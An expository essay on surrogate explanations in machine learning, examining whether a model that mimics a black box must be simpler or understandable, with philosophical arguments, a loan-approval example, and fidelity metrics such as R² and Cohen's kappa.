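# Does a model that explains a black box have to be simpler or easier to understand than the black box?

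## What a surrogate explanation is and what is in dispute

A surrogate explanation uses one machine-learning model to explain another. The model being explained is a black box, meaning its users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The explanation is a known model, such as a list of if-then rules, whose structure and workings the explainer can inspect. If the two models give the same outputs, studying the known model should teach people something about the black box. Most researchers also require the known model to be simple enough for people to understand. A minority view is that the match between the models' outputs provides the explanation, and that the known model can be as complicated as the black box.

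Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, give the example of COMPAS, which scores the risk that an offender will commit further crimes. The company behind it treats its workings as proprietary. Other models are opaque even when nothing is hidden, because they contain too much for a person to follow. Someone who reads every weight in a neural network will still not know why it gave one answer rather than another.

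A lender might train a neural network on the records of past borrowers. The network takes four features of an applicant (yearly income, existing debt, years in the current job, and missed payments over the last two years) and returns "approve" or "refuse". Real credit data look similar but have more features. Among the data sets in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), one from the credit-scoring company FICO has 10,459 records with 23 features each, and one on loan approvals has 480 records with 11. Burkart and Huber (2020) observe in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* that an applicant whose loan is approved will probably never ask for a detailed explanation, while one who is refused has good reason to want it.

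### How to make a surrogate

A surrogate is a known model trained or constructed to imitate a black box. Making one does not require access to the black box's internals. To imitate a lender's network, for example, the explainer runs a set of real or invented applicants through it and records each answer. She then trains a second model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce those answers. (A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as "more than one missed payment?", with a verdict at the end of each branch.) The training does not use data on whether the borrowers repaid their loans.

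Burkart and Huber write the task as an optimisation problem:

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{I}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} S(w(x), b(x))$$

Here $b(x)$ is the black box's answer for input $x$, $w(x)$ is a candidate surrogate's answer, and $S$ is a penalty that grows as the two answers move apart. The explainer averages the penalty over a collection of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and keeps the candidate with the lowest average. Ordinary training has the same form, with the true label in place of $b(x)$. $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of models she searches, and it matters a good deal for the dispute.

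The choice of $\mathcal{X}$ determines how much of the black box the surrogate covers. A global surrogate imitates the black box everywhere, or at least across the range of inputs it is likely to receive. A local surrogate imitates it only near one input, for instance among applicants who resemble one person the lender turned down. LIME, a well-known explanation method, builds local surrogates. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) illustrate the difference with a hypothetical network that has learned to return the absolute value of a number. The function $f(x) = x$ reproduces the network perfectly for positive inputs but is wrong for every negative one.

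Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding surrogate explanations* that making a surrogate more local, so that it covers a smaller region, allows a better trade-off between its size and how closely it imitates the black box. A global surrogate may average over groups that the black box treats quite differently, a danger that *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes as smoothing away distinct regimes.

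### Fidelity and accuracy

How well a surrogate works depends on its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the black box. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is how closely outputs match the truth. Suppose the explainer's surrogate is a single rule: refuse anyone with two or more missed payments or with debts above half of yearly income, and approve everyone else. She tests it on four past borrowers whose loans have ended.

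| Borrower | Income | Debt | Years in job | Missed payments | Black box | Surrogate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52,000 | 8,000 | 6 | 0 | approve | approve | repaid |
| B | 31,000 | 12,000 | 3 | 2 | refuse | refuse | repaid |
| C | 40,000 | 25,000 | 9 | 0 | approve | refuse | defaulted |
| D | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 1 | approve | approve | repaid |

The surrogate agrees with the black box, the lender's network, on three of the four borrowers. The network is right about only two, since it rejected B, who repaid, and accepted C, who did not. The surrogate is right about three because it rejects C, but that correct decision misrepresents what the network does. The surrogate also rejects B, and it should repeat this mistake if its purpose is to show how the network behaves.

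A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the black box constrain each other. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. So if a black box classifies 85 of 100 borrowers correctly and a surrogate agrees with it on 95, the surrogate must classify between 80 and 90 correctly.

### Two conditions in one definition

Guidotti and colleagues defined the problem in a way that later authors have widely used. Given a black box $b$ and a data set, solving the "black box model explanation problem" means finding a comprehensible global predictor $c_g$ that can mimic $b$ and for which one can derive explanations of its logic in terms a human can understand. Their definition for single decisions is the same, except that the predictor is local. Elsewhere in the survey, they more loosely describe an explanation as an "interface" between people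 and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy and comprehensible.

The surrogate must mimic the black box, and people must be able to understand the surrogate. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the other. Anyone can understand the rule "approve everybody", but it imitates the lender's network very poorly. A second neural network, trained on the first one's answers, might imitate it almost perfectly and be no easier to follow. People are supposed to understand the logic behind the surrogate, $c_g$. They learn about the black box, $b$, only insofar as $c_g$ matches it.

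Formal versions of the comprehension condition tend not to mention people. Burkart and Huber build it into $\mathcal{I}$, the set of models open to the search, which might contain only decision trees of depth 3 because someone has already decided that people can read such trees. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026), which uses sets of logical rules to imitate networks trained on people's tastes in recipes, defines approximation and explanation separately. A known model is an *approximation* of the black box on some region of inputs if its error there is within a small tolerance of the lowest error that any model of its class can reach. It is an *explanation* if its complexity, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, also stays below a fixed threshold. A rule set that reproduced the network perfectly but exceeded the threshold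 would therefore be an approximation but not an explanation.

Engineers use the word "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow computer simulation. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), the stand-in often comes from a flexible family such as neural networks, and can itself be hard to understand. So people already build models that meet only the matching condition and call them surrogates. They disagree about whether such a model explains anything.

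### The claim and its rival

The disputed claim is that if a known model matches a black box, it explains the black box, no matter how large the model is or whether anyone can understand it.

The closest position to this in the philosophical literature is that of Erasmus and colleagues, who argue that making an explanation more complex may make it worse, or impossible for anyone to understand, but does not stop it from being an explanation. In their view, a complete list of a network's weights and connections, together with its input values and the rule for choosing the final class, already explains why the network classified an image as it did. Their thesis is about explanation in general, however, and applying it to surrogates takes a further step. They discuss surrogates mostly as a form of *interpretation*, which they define as turning one explanation into a more understandable one. They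 therefore keep the comprehension condition for interpretation, even though they drop it for explanation.

The rival claim is that a model nobody can understand explains nothing. The philosopher Will Fleisher treats understanding as the fundamental concept in his account of transparency, interpretability and explainability, which makes it hard for him to accept an explanation that in principle helps no one. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, ties interpretability to a given person's capacity to understand how a model reaches its predictions, and accepts that two people may therefore judge the same model differently.

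Suppose the lender gives a rejected applicant a decision tree with 40,000 branches that agrees with the network on every possible application. The disputed claim implies that she now has an explanation, even though she cannot take it in, whereas the rival claim implies that she has a second black box. This disagreement is only partly about the meaning of "explain". A computer program could search the tree for the smallest change in her circumstances that would have turned the refusal into an approval, and she could check the result without reading the other branches. Whether that benefit comes from the tree, or only from the short answer the program extracted from it, depends on what an explanation is for.

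### Compactness, comprehension and fidelity

Researchers measure at least three things when they compare surrogates, though much of the literature treats "interpretability" as one quantity. A surrogate can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

Measuring fidelity requires only the two models and some inputs. Fidelity can mean agreement on a finite sample, as with the four borrowers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter standard, calling a surrogate "faithful" only if it gives the same answer as the original on every input in the domain of interest.

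Compactness is the size of a model, measured by a count such as the number of rules, tree nodes or nonzero coefficients. A program can compute it instantly, which partly explains its popularity. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers generally use a model's size to estimate how comprehensible it is, and described this as a rough approximation.

Comprehension is what people can do with a model, such as predict its outputs or find its errors, and measuring it means testing people. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, treats brevity as one of the most common proxies for interpretability but adds that only evaluation with people can establish interpretability itself. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) make a similar distinction in philosophy in *Why We Care About Understanding*. They argue that a person who understands a domain can compress it, because she need not store what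 she can predict, but that the compression is not the understanding. A shorter surrogate for the loan classifier could therefore be harder to understand than a longer one. One surrogate might be a single formula that weighs debt, income, missed payments and years in the job against a cut-off, and another might be six plain rules. The formula is shorter, but a loan officer might be better at predicting outputs or finding errors with the rules.

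Fidelity and compactness often conflict, because a closer imitation tends to need more parts. *Context-Adaptive Inference* describes the aim of surrogate design as minimising unfaithfulness plus complexity, with the designer choosing how much weight to give complexity. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) let a language model, GPT-6 Astra, query 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke. GPT-6 Astra saw only the models' predictions, and it wrote a surrogate for each model as a sum of simple terms, such as a weight on a symptom, a change in the slope of the risk at a certain age, or a product of two inputs. For comparison, a human analyst's procedure produced a 42-term surrogate for each model. On $R^2$, a score that reaches 1 when two sets of predictions agree perfectly, the language model's surrogates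 averaged 0.976 and the analyst's 0.959, and the language model's scored higher on 28 of the 32 models. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about three times as many as the analyst's.

The language model's surrogates have higher fidelity than the analyst's but are less compact. Liu and Yang describe these longer surrogates as testable, but not as something a clinician reads at a glance. They did not try either kind on clinicians, and it is not obvious that a surrogate with 42 terms would be much easier to read than one with 128.

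## The argument that a match is enough to explain

Erasmus and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science to argue that whether something is an explanation does not depend on how hard it is to understand.

### The indefeasibility thesis

Every explanation has something to be explained, which philosophers call the *explanandum*, something that explains it, the *explanans*, and a process that connects the two. When a steel ball starts to roll across a flat table, the explanandum is that the ball moved. The explanans is a law (magnetic fields attract iron-bearing metals) together with a fact (someone brought a magnet close). The process is deduction, since the movement follows from the law and the fact. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out this pattern in 1948 as the *deductive-nomological* model, where "nomological" means that at least one premise must be a law.

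Now replace the simple law with detailed ones about magnetic force, friction and motion. The explanation becomes harder to follow, but the ball's movement still follows from it. If an outcome $x$ follows from a law $L$ and facts $E$, and a longer list of laws entails $L$, then $x$ follows from the longer list too:

$$L, E \vdash x \quad\text{and}\quad L_1,\dots,L_n \vdash L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L_1,\dots,L_n, E \vdash x$$

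The longer version still consists of laws, facts and a deduction, so it is the same kind of explanation. Erasmus and colleagues argue likewise for three other accounts. In Hempel's *inductive-statistical* model, the premises make the outcome probable instead of certain, and an extra premise may change the probability but not the type of inference. Wesley Salmon explained events by tracing the causal processes behind them, and the "new mechanists" do so by showing how parts and their activities produce the events. A causal or mechanistic explanation is still an explanation after more processes or parts are added. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, which they call the *indefeasibility thesis*.

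They distinguish adding premises from changing them. Someone explaining why salt dissolves might add that "hexed" salt, meaning salt under a spell, dissolves too. The addition is useless, but she still has an explanation. If she says instead that only hexed salt dissolves, she has replaced a law with a falsehood and no longer has an explanation. By the same reasoning, adding a thousand correct branches to a decision tree could not stop it from being an explanation, though adding a wrong branch might.

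Complexity can still prevent understanding. Many philosophers hold that to understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and also meet some further condition, such as "grasping" the explanation. Meeting that condition depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that a radiologist cannot. *What is Interpretability?* gives the example of an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and agreed with experts on 90% of images in a clinical trial. Erasmus and colleagues concede that most users would find the full list of the network's weights and input values extremely difficult to understand, even though the network's answer for an image follows from that list.

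### An account on which complexity does count

Whether the thesis holds depends on which account of explanation one accepts. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, agrees that it does for the four accounts above but points to a fifth, Philip Kitcher's *unificationist* account. According to Kitcher, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for instance, cover the planets, the tides and the flight of a cannonball. The mammogram network does badly by this standard because each of its many weights counts as a separate premise, and together they yield only classifications of breast images. Prasetya concludes that such networks are not explainable in the unificationist sense.

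Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that he has confused being an explanation with being a good one. A derivation that unifies less may advance understanding less, but they see no reason to deny that it explains. Their reply works only if Kitcher was grading theories, as they read him. If he was setting out which derivations explain at all, the thesis fails on his account.

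Even so, the simplicity that unificationists want is a small number of principles, and these can be hard to understand. Prasetya notes that the Schrödinger equation takes more mathematics to understand than Newton's law of gravitation, and that this difficulty makes no difference to unification. He also leaves open the possibility that a small set of principles could generate all of a network's weights. A tree with 40,000 branches might therefore count as simple if three principles generated every branch, although nobody could read it. A critic can therefore insist on simple explanations even if people can't understand them.

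### From the network to a surrogate

Erasmus and colleagues' list of weights describes the network itself. A surrogate is a different model, so extending their argument to surrogates takes another premise. An explanation of why the lender's network refused an applicant would need a full description of the known model, the applicant's four features, and the added premise that the network always answers as the known model does. The refusal follows from these premises however long the description is.

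However, a deduction can be valid without explaining anything. A table could list every possible application to the lender, with incomes and debts in whole dollars up to some limit, and the network's answer beside each. The table would match the network perfectly, and anyone could deduce the refusal by looking up the right row. But Hempel denied that a summary of finitely many particular cases could be a law, so by his own standard the table would not explain the refusal.

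Páez (2026), in *Axe the X in XAI*, argues that the list of weights fails the same requirement because it is a set of particular statements about one custom-made device. He is right that the list lacks the generality Hempel wanted, but it does more than summarise past cases, since the weights also determine the output for inputs that nobody has tried. Páez also doubts that the causal accounts apply. The "signals" that pass between a network's nodes are numbers, so describing them as causal processes is an analogy. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* makes the related complaint that philosophers developed these accounts mainly for concrete phenomena and now apply them to mathematical objects.

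Another problem is that a surrogate may be related to the black box much as a falling barometer is to a storm. The barometer lets a sailor infer that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm, because it plays no part in producing it. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that critics have long faulted the older accounts for neglecting causes in this way.

*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary contest to predict how far a wheel turns when someone turns the crank of a sealed gearbox. The top teams combine their entries into one enormous model, which predicts the wheel's rotation very precisely. But the model contains no gears and doesn't show what is inside the box, since two gearboxes with different insides can behave identically. Making the model smaller would not help. The model might explain why the wheel turned as far as it did,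 in the sense that it shows the turn fits a general pattern, but it cannot explain how the gearbox produced the turn. Anyone who says that a match is enough to explain has to specify which of these two kinds of explanation they mean.

### Approximation, isomorphism and familiarity

Erasmus and colleagues treat surrogates as a means of interpretation, so they need to say why understanding the new explanation should help anyone understand the old one. They answer that the two explanations must be suitably related, and they consider two such relations, approximation and isomorphism.

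A surrogate approximates a network when their outputs are close, but this helps with interpretation only if people can be expected to find the surrogate easier to understand. A small decision tree may be easier because it leaves things out. Adding branches to make the tree more faithful reduces that benefit, and trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. Eventually the tree's only advantage is that it presents nearly the same process in a different kind of model. Erasmus and colleagues say that interpretation by approximation has then, in a way, become interpretation by isomorphism.

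They use "isomorphism" loosely here. Strictly, two structures are isomorphic when their parts correspond one to one and are related in the same way. Identical outputs do not guarantee this. For example, one program can compute the absolute value of a number by removing any minus sign, and another by squaring the number and taking the square root. Likewise, a perfectly faithful tree computes the same function as the network but need not go through the same steps.

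The looser sense is enough for their main point, that an equivalent model can help without being smaller. Someone who understands a model may not understand its equivalents, just as someone who understands an English sentence may not understand its Finnish translation. But a person who doesn't understand the Finnish can be given the English, which will help her even if it is longer, because she knows the language. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that researchers favour trees as surrogates partly because tree-like structures are so common in everyday life, and they warn against presuming that only simple or linear models can be understood. Nearest-neighbour methods, for example, which classify a new case by finding the most similar old ones, could also serve as surrogates for people who know them.

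So Erasmus and colleagues support the idea that a useful surrogate may be as complex as the black box, but not that any match is enough, because an interpretation fails if it leaves its user no better off.

Familiarity is also a doubtful guide to understanding. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a disagreement about this in the philosophy of science. Some have argued that familiarity can give understanding, while others, including Hempel, thought it irrelevant to whether an explanation is sound. Surrogates give some reason to side with Hempel. A loan officer who has used small decision trees for years may find the form of one with 40,000 branches familiar and still be unable to predict its decision on the next applicant.

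### The copy objection

If matching the black box is enough to explain it, a perfect copy should explain it. The lender could copy its network's file and give the copy to an applicant it refused. The copy would match the original on every input, but the applicant would learn nothing about why the lender refused her. The network also matches itself on every input, so by this reasoning it would already explain itself.

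Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a completely faithful surrogate would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. She concludes that surrogate explanations must be wrong somewhere. Páez uses her conclusion against Erasmus and colleagues, who require an explanation to be true. If surrogates are always partly false, none can count as an explanation by that standard.

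But two models can agree on every output without being the same model. Some networks, for instance, have exactly equivalent trees, and a tree may be useful in ways the network is not. Rudin's argument shows that a duplicate is redundant, but not that every exact surrogate is redundant or that every surrogate must be false.

Erasmus and colleagues could accept that the copy explains the network. On their view, a full description of the network already explains it, and a description of the copy contains the same information. But the copy is not an interpretation, because it is exactly as hard to understand as the original. This answer is consistent, but it means that anyone with the network's weights has an explanation before doing any research.

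Páez considers the position "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is just whatever causes or states produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them. Erasmus and colleagues themselves reject that reading, because it would make networks explainable in a sense that is irrelevant to what people want from explainable AI. Much the same objection applies to a list of weights that nobody can use.

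Páez argues that the position is false if an explanation has to be a true description that someone can give, because nobody can verify a network's hidden weights when many different settings produce equivalent models. This is unconvincing for the network's owner, who can read the weights from a file. Other settings would behave the same way, but that doesn't make her unsure which ones her network has. The argument does hold for an outsider who can only query the network. She therefore has a reason to build a surrogate, because she can inspect all of its parts.

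An account of every step can still leave people puzzled. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 1992) tells a fable about scientists who study a box that receives strings of bits and turns on a red or a green light. They can explain each microscopic step. When they feed in the same 10,000 bits again and again, the same light comes on, but the program almost always passes through different intermediate states. Knowing the steps does not tell them why such different states lead to the same light. An analyst with a duplicate of the lender's network, and every weight visible, could be in the same position.

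### Knowledge that the known model brings with it

The best reply to the copy objection is to require that people already knew something about the known model before anyone matched it to the black box. For example, they may have had a theory about it, proved something about how it behaves, or known how to use a model of that form. This requirement rules out a copy, because people have no such prior knowledge of it.

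Imagine that the lender's network turns out to match a formula with several hundred terms, which credit analysts derived years ago from a theory of why borrowers default. A mathematician has proved that, under this formula, a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal if everything else stays the same. Let $K$ be the formula and $b$ the network, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", and let $x'$ be the same application as $x$ but with a higher income. If $K$ and $b$ agree on every application, the result carries over:

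$$K(x') \ge K(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b(x') \ge b(x)$$

The lender now knows something about its network that it could not have established by testing it on a few thousand applications. Any other fact about the formula's outputs also carries over to the network, but facts about how the formula computes those outputs do not.

A proof about every application needs an exact match. If the two models agree on only 99% of applicants, the network might still refuse someone because she earns more. Averages can tolerate some disagreement, since with 99% agreement the approval rates of the network and the formula can differ by at most one percentage point.

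This reply makes comprehension a requirement again. That is clearly so if the knowledge consists in a familiar form, since a form can only be familiar to someone. If the knowledge consists in a theory or a proof, less comprehension is needed. Somebody, or perhaps another program, must be able to use the result about income, but that requires understanding only this fact about the known model, not all the terms of its formula.

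Some would say that a fact obtained in this way still does not explain why the network behaves as it does. People make a similar complaint about Georges Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. The proof relies on a computer for steps too long to hold in mind. Erasmus and colleagues use it as an example of a case where one might want a new, shorter deduction of the same result. A person can have excellent grounds for believing the theorem and still want a proof she can follow.

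The reply therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in dispute. When a model matches a black box, what we know about the model can be applied to the black box. The model can be very large, but we have to know something about it first.

### The pragmatic objection

Some philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, hold that judging an explanation requires considering who asked for it and what they wanted to know. A critic who agrees with them would say that a list of weights explains nothing to a radiologist who cannot use it.

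Erasmus and colleagues answer that this gets the relation between explanation and understanding backwards. Understanding something requires an explanation of it, but that doesn't mean every explanation must produce understanding. A student can give an explanation she does not yet understand, and doing so is part of how people learn. They add that one can choose an account of explanation to suit the occasion without making the audience part of the definition.

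Erasmus and colleagues' logic is sound, but it does not refute the pragmatist, who need not have made the mistaken inference. She may start from the purpose of explanations and conclude that an explanation that could never serve it is defective. They also argue that keeping the two words apart makes it easier to see where the difficulty with complex networks lies. That is a good reason to adopt their vocabulary, but not to think that a list of weights gives people what they asked for.

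Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, proposes giving up on explaining black boxes in the traditional sense and aiming directly for understanding. He argues that explanations must be true and that nobody can obtain the true causal story behind a deep network's decision. One of his reasons is that many such networks are stochastic, meaning that they involve chance. This reason is weak, because much of the chance he describes enters during training, and he writes in his later chapter that the trained model does not behave stochastically. His other reason is the number of interdependent values inside a network, which is close to saying that the network is too complex to explain, a claim that contradicts the indefeasibility thesis.

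Páez argues that understanding can rest on representations that are not strictly true. A subway map distorts distances but helps passengers because it shows the right lines and stations, and an inexact surrogate might help similarly. He judges a surrogate by its fit with the black box, by how openly its makers state its limits, and by whether its intended users can comprehend it. Those users include doctors and parole officers who will never become computer scientists and may have little time. He notes that no method in Guidotti and colleagues' survey came with a real experiment on how long people took to understand a surrogate.

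Páez also doubts that knowing how inputs relate to outputs is enough. Someone has a functional understanding of why an alarm clock beeps if they know that its owner set it for seven, and a mechanistic understanding if they know that a circuit has closed. Páez thinks that functional understanding of a network gives poor grounds for trusting it on new kinds of data, or for deciding who is to blame when it causes harm. He prefers surrogates, which he believes show how the parts of a system depend on one another. But a surrogate trained only on a network's answers shows how the surrogate's own parts depend on one another, so it is not clear that it offers more than functional understanding of the network.

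In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez describes understanding as success in using what one knows, for example to say what would have happened if things had been different, or to repair or game a system. By this test, the applicant who has a program to search her 40,000-branch tree understands something about the lender's network. Páez also draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who sets a harder test for whether a theory is intelligible. It requires a scientist to recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation, which the applicant cannot do with her tree. The tree's size matters much more on de Regt's test than on Páez's, where she can use a program to search it.

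### A surrogate as a scientific theory

Van Fraassen also developed *constructive empiricism*, the view that a scientific theory should agree with everything people can observe but need not be true about what they cannot observe. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply this view to surrogates, treating the black box's answers as the observations and the surrogate as the theory. They do not claim that the surrogate reveals the black box's real reasoning.

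Their standard of fit is stricter than usual because the surrogate must reproduce every recorded answer exactly, but looser because they do not promise that it will be right about inputs nobody has tried. They also require a procedure for revising the surrogate whenever a new answer contradicts it. The surrogate must belong to a type of model, chosen and described in advance, that lets people trace how it handles an input. Its makers must document all this well enough for an outsider to audit and maintain the surrogate. They treat compactness and comprehensibility as "pragmatic virtues", reasons to prefer one adequate surrogate to another, but fit takes precedence when they conflict with it.

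They tested the idea on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes using seven measurements. For each animal, LIME scored how much each measurement had contributed to the network's answer, and an algorithm kept at most the top three. The algorithm then built rules in the form of boxes, each giving a range for the chosen measurements and a class. If a new animal fell outside every relevant box, the algorithm stretched a box or added one. If the animal fell into a box with the wrong class, the algorithm broke up that box and reassigned its contents. The algorithm would have allowed a fourth measurement and started again if two animals had matched on all the chosen measurements but received different answers from the network, but this never happened. Of the 4,177 animals, 187 led to a revision, and the final surrogate agreed with the network on all 4,177 using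 only 20 boxes.

That is a remarkably compact surrogate for a perfect fit, but the count of boxes doesn't include LIME or the network, and a user needs both to apply the rules to a new animal. The user first has to run LIME to learn which measurements to look at, and LIME queries the network on 5,000 altered versions of the input. Páez also notes that LIME's results can differ when someone repeats the sampling, so a second run might send the same animal to a different set of boxes.

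Müller and colleagues' requirements exclude a copy of the network, because people could not trace its workings in an interpretable way. The requirements may not exclude a table of every past input and answer. This table fits all the observations, and its keeper can update it, trace each entry and document it. The algorithm would have produced something close to such a table if it had given each animal its own box. The main objection to the table is that it is not compact, but Müller and colleagues treat compactness as a matter of usefulness, not adequacy.

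Müller and colleagues also describe the surrogate as a store of information rather than an explanation. People query it through "interfaces". One interface returns the rule that covers a particular animal, and another finds the nearest box with a different class, to show what would have changed the answer. The researchers expect interface designers to fit each answer to the person who asked, while the surrogate grows as far as the observations require.

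## How agreement between outputs is measured and what it leaves open

Müller and colleagues' surrogate matched the network on every animal in their data, but might not match it on other animals. A fidelity score measures agreement only on a particular set of inputs, and the same two models can score very differently on another set. Even with a score close to 100%, the explainer may not learn what they most wanted to know.

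### Fidelity as a number

For a classifier, fidelity is the probability that the black box $b$ and the surrogate $g$ give the same answer to an input drawn at random from a stated distribution $D$:

$$F_D(b,g) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,b(x) = g(x)\,]$$

The exact rate of agreement between two models usually can't be computed, so evaluators run both on a sample and report the share of matching answers. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) defines fidelity as this share. If a surrogate matches the lender's network on 970 of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, its fidelity across all applicants is probably between 96% and 98%. If it matches on all 1,000, the two models could still disagree about 3 in every 1,000 applicants, or 3,000 in a million.

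When the black box returns a number instead of a class, exact matches are rare, and researchers often use $R^2$:

$$R^2(b,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(b(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(b(x))}$$

The fraction compares the surrogate's squared error with how much the black box's outputs vary. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always returns the black box's average output scores 0. A surrogate with a larger squared error than that gets a negative score.

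Other formulas can score the same surrogate very differently. Suppose a network sets interest rates at 9% for half of all borrowers and 11% for the other half. A surrogate that predicts 10% for everyone has an $R^2$ of 0, because it captures none of the variation. *Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* uses another score for regression: 1 minus the average gap between the two predictions, with each gap divided by the larger prediction. The same surrogate scores 0.90 under this formula.

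Simple agreement between classifiers has a similar weakness. If the lender's network approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 90%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that psychologists devised for comparing two human judges, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each model kept its own approval rate but their answers were independent. For the surrogate that approves everyone, $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For a surrogate that approves 90% of applicants and agrees with the network on 95%, $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and kappa is 0.72.

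Kappa is still an average over all applicants. It helps to report fidelity separately for those the network refused, because the surrogate that approves everyone is wrong about all of them.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

People often accept a black box because it predicts better than simpler models. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested whether a high-fidelity surrogate keeps that advantage. For each of three data sets, Eshbaugh trained a neural network on the true values and a linear surrogate on the network's predictions. (A linear model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight.) Eshbaugh also trained a second linear model, the baseline, directly on the true values.

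Eshbaugh calls the $R^2$ between a network $f$ and its best linear surrogate the *linearity score*, $\lambda(f)$. It is the formula above with $g$ restricted to linear models, and it measures how closely the network behaves like a linear model. Eshbaugh tested the score on artificial data that followed the curve $y = x \sin(x)$ between −4 and 4, plus a little noise. A straight line cannot fit this curve. The network predicted the true values with an $R^2$ of 0.98, whereas both linear models had an $R^2$ of about −0.01. The linearity score was also about −0.01.

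The next data set recorded people's medical insurance costs. The linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced most of the variation in the network's predictions. However, the surrogate predicted the true costs less accurately than the baseline did. Its $R^2$ was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the baseline and 0.87 for the network.

Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to the nonlinear part of its behaviour, which the surrogate could not copy. That explains the gap between the surrogate and the network, but not the gap between the surrogate and the baseline. If the network had captured the linear trend in the data correctly, its best linear copy would have been the same as the baseline. Either the network got this trend somewhat wrong, or the two linear models were fitted or tested differently.

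The surrogate may still describe the network well, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know why the network beats a simple formula, because the reason lies in the 8% of variation that the surrogate leaves out.

Eshbaugh's last experiment used house prices in California. The network was trained on the middle 80% of the income distribution, and Eshbaugh then tested both the network and its surrogate on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%. The linearity score, which measures the surrogate's fidelity to the network, was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top range. But the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller at the top, where the network's error rose from 0.519 to 0.927. Someone looking only at the linearity score could not have known that the network had become the less accurate model. Fidelity was stable rather than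 high, though, since 0.65 is not a close match.

$R^2$ fell to 0.289 at the bottom of the income range. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear there, which may be right, but $R^2$ also falls when the black box's outputs vary less. An average squared gap of 1 between the two models' outputs gives an $R^2$ of 0.9 if the black box's outputs have a variance of 10, and 0.5 if they have a variance of 2. Anyone who compares fidelity between groups should therefore also report the size of the gap.

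### Agreement near the decision boundary

Suppose the lender tests a surrogate on 1,000 applicants and finds that it agrees with the network on 97% of them. If both models approve 90% of applicants, kappa is 0.83, which is also high. But all 30 disagreements are among the 50 applicants nearest the network's decision boundary, where its output changes from "approve" to "refuse". The surrogate matches the network on only 20 of these 50, so its fidelity near the boundary is 40%, lower than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

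Most applicants are easy cases, so the network and the surrogate tend to disagree mainly about those near the cutoff. If the network refuses people whose debts exceed 50% of their income, and the surrogate refuses those above 55%, they disagree only about people in between. Both models refuse an applicant with debts of 58%. If she relies on the surrogate and pays her debts down to 54% before applying again, the network will still refuse her.

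One way to look for this problem is to compare counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have received a different answer. *Unifying VXAI* describes a test in which the explainer generates counterfactuals from both models for the same inputs, and their similarity is taken as a sign of how closely the decision boundaries match. For the applicant above, the network's nearest counterfactual has debts of 50% and the surrogate's has debts of 55%. The test also requires a definition of "nearest" when the features have different units, such as how many dollars of debt count as the same size of change as one missed payment.

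Overall fidelity depends on the share of applicants near the boundary, which was 5% in the lender's sample. If a recession raises that share to 20%, and the rates of agreement near the boundary and away from it stay the same, overall fidelity falls from 97% to 88%, although neither model has changed.

### The choice of neighbourhood

Before measuring how well a local surrogate agrees with the black box, the explainer has to choose a neighbourhood of inputs around the case. Different neighbourhoods can give different explanations of the same decision, even when each surrogate fits its own neighbourhood perfectly.

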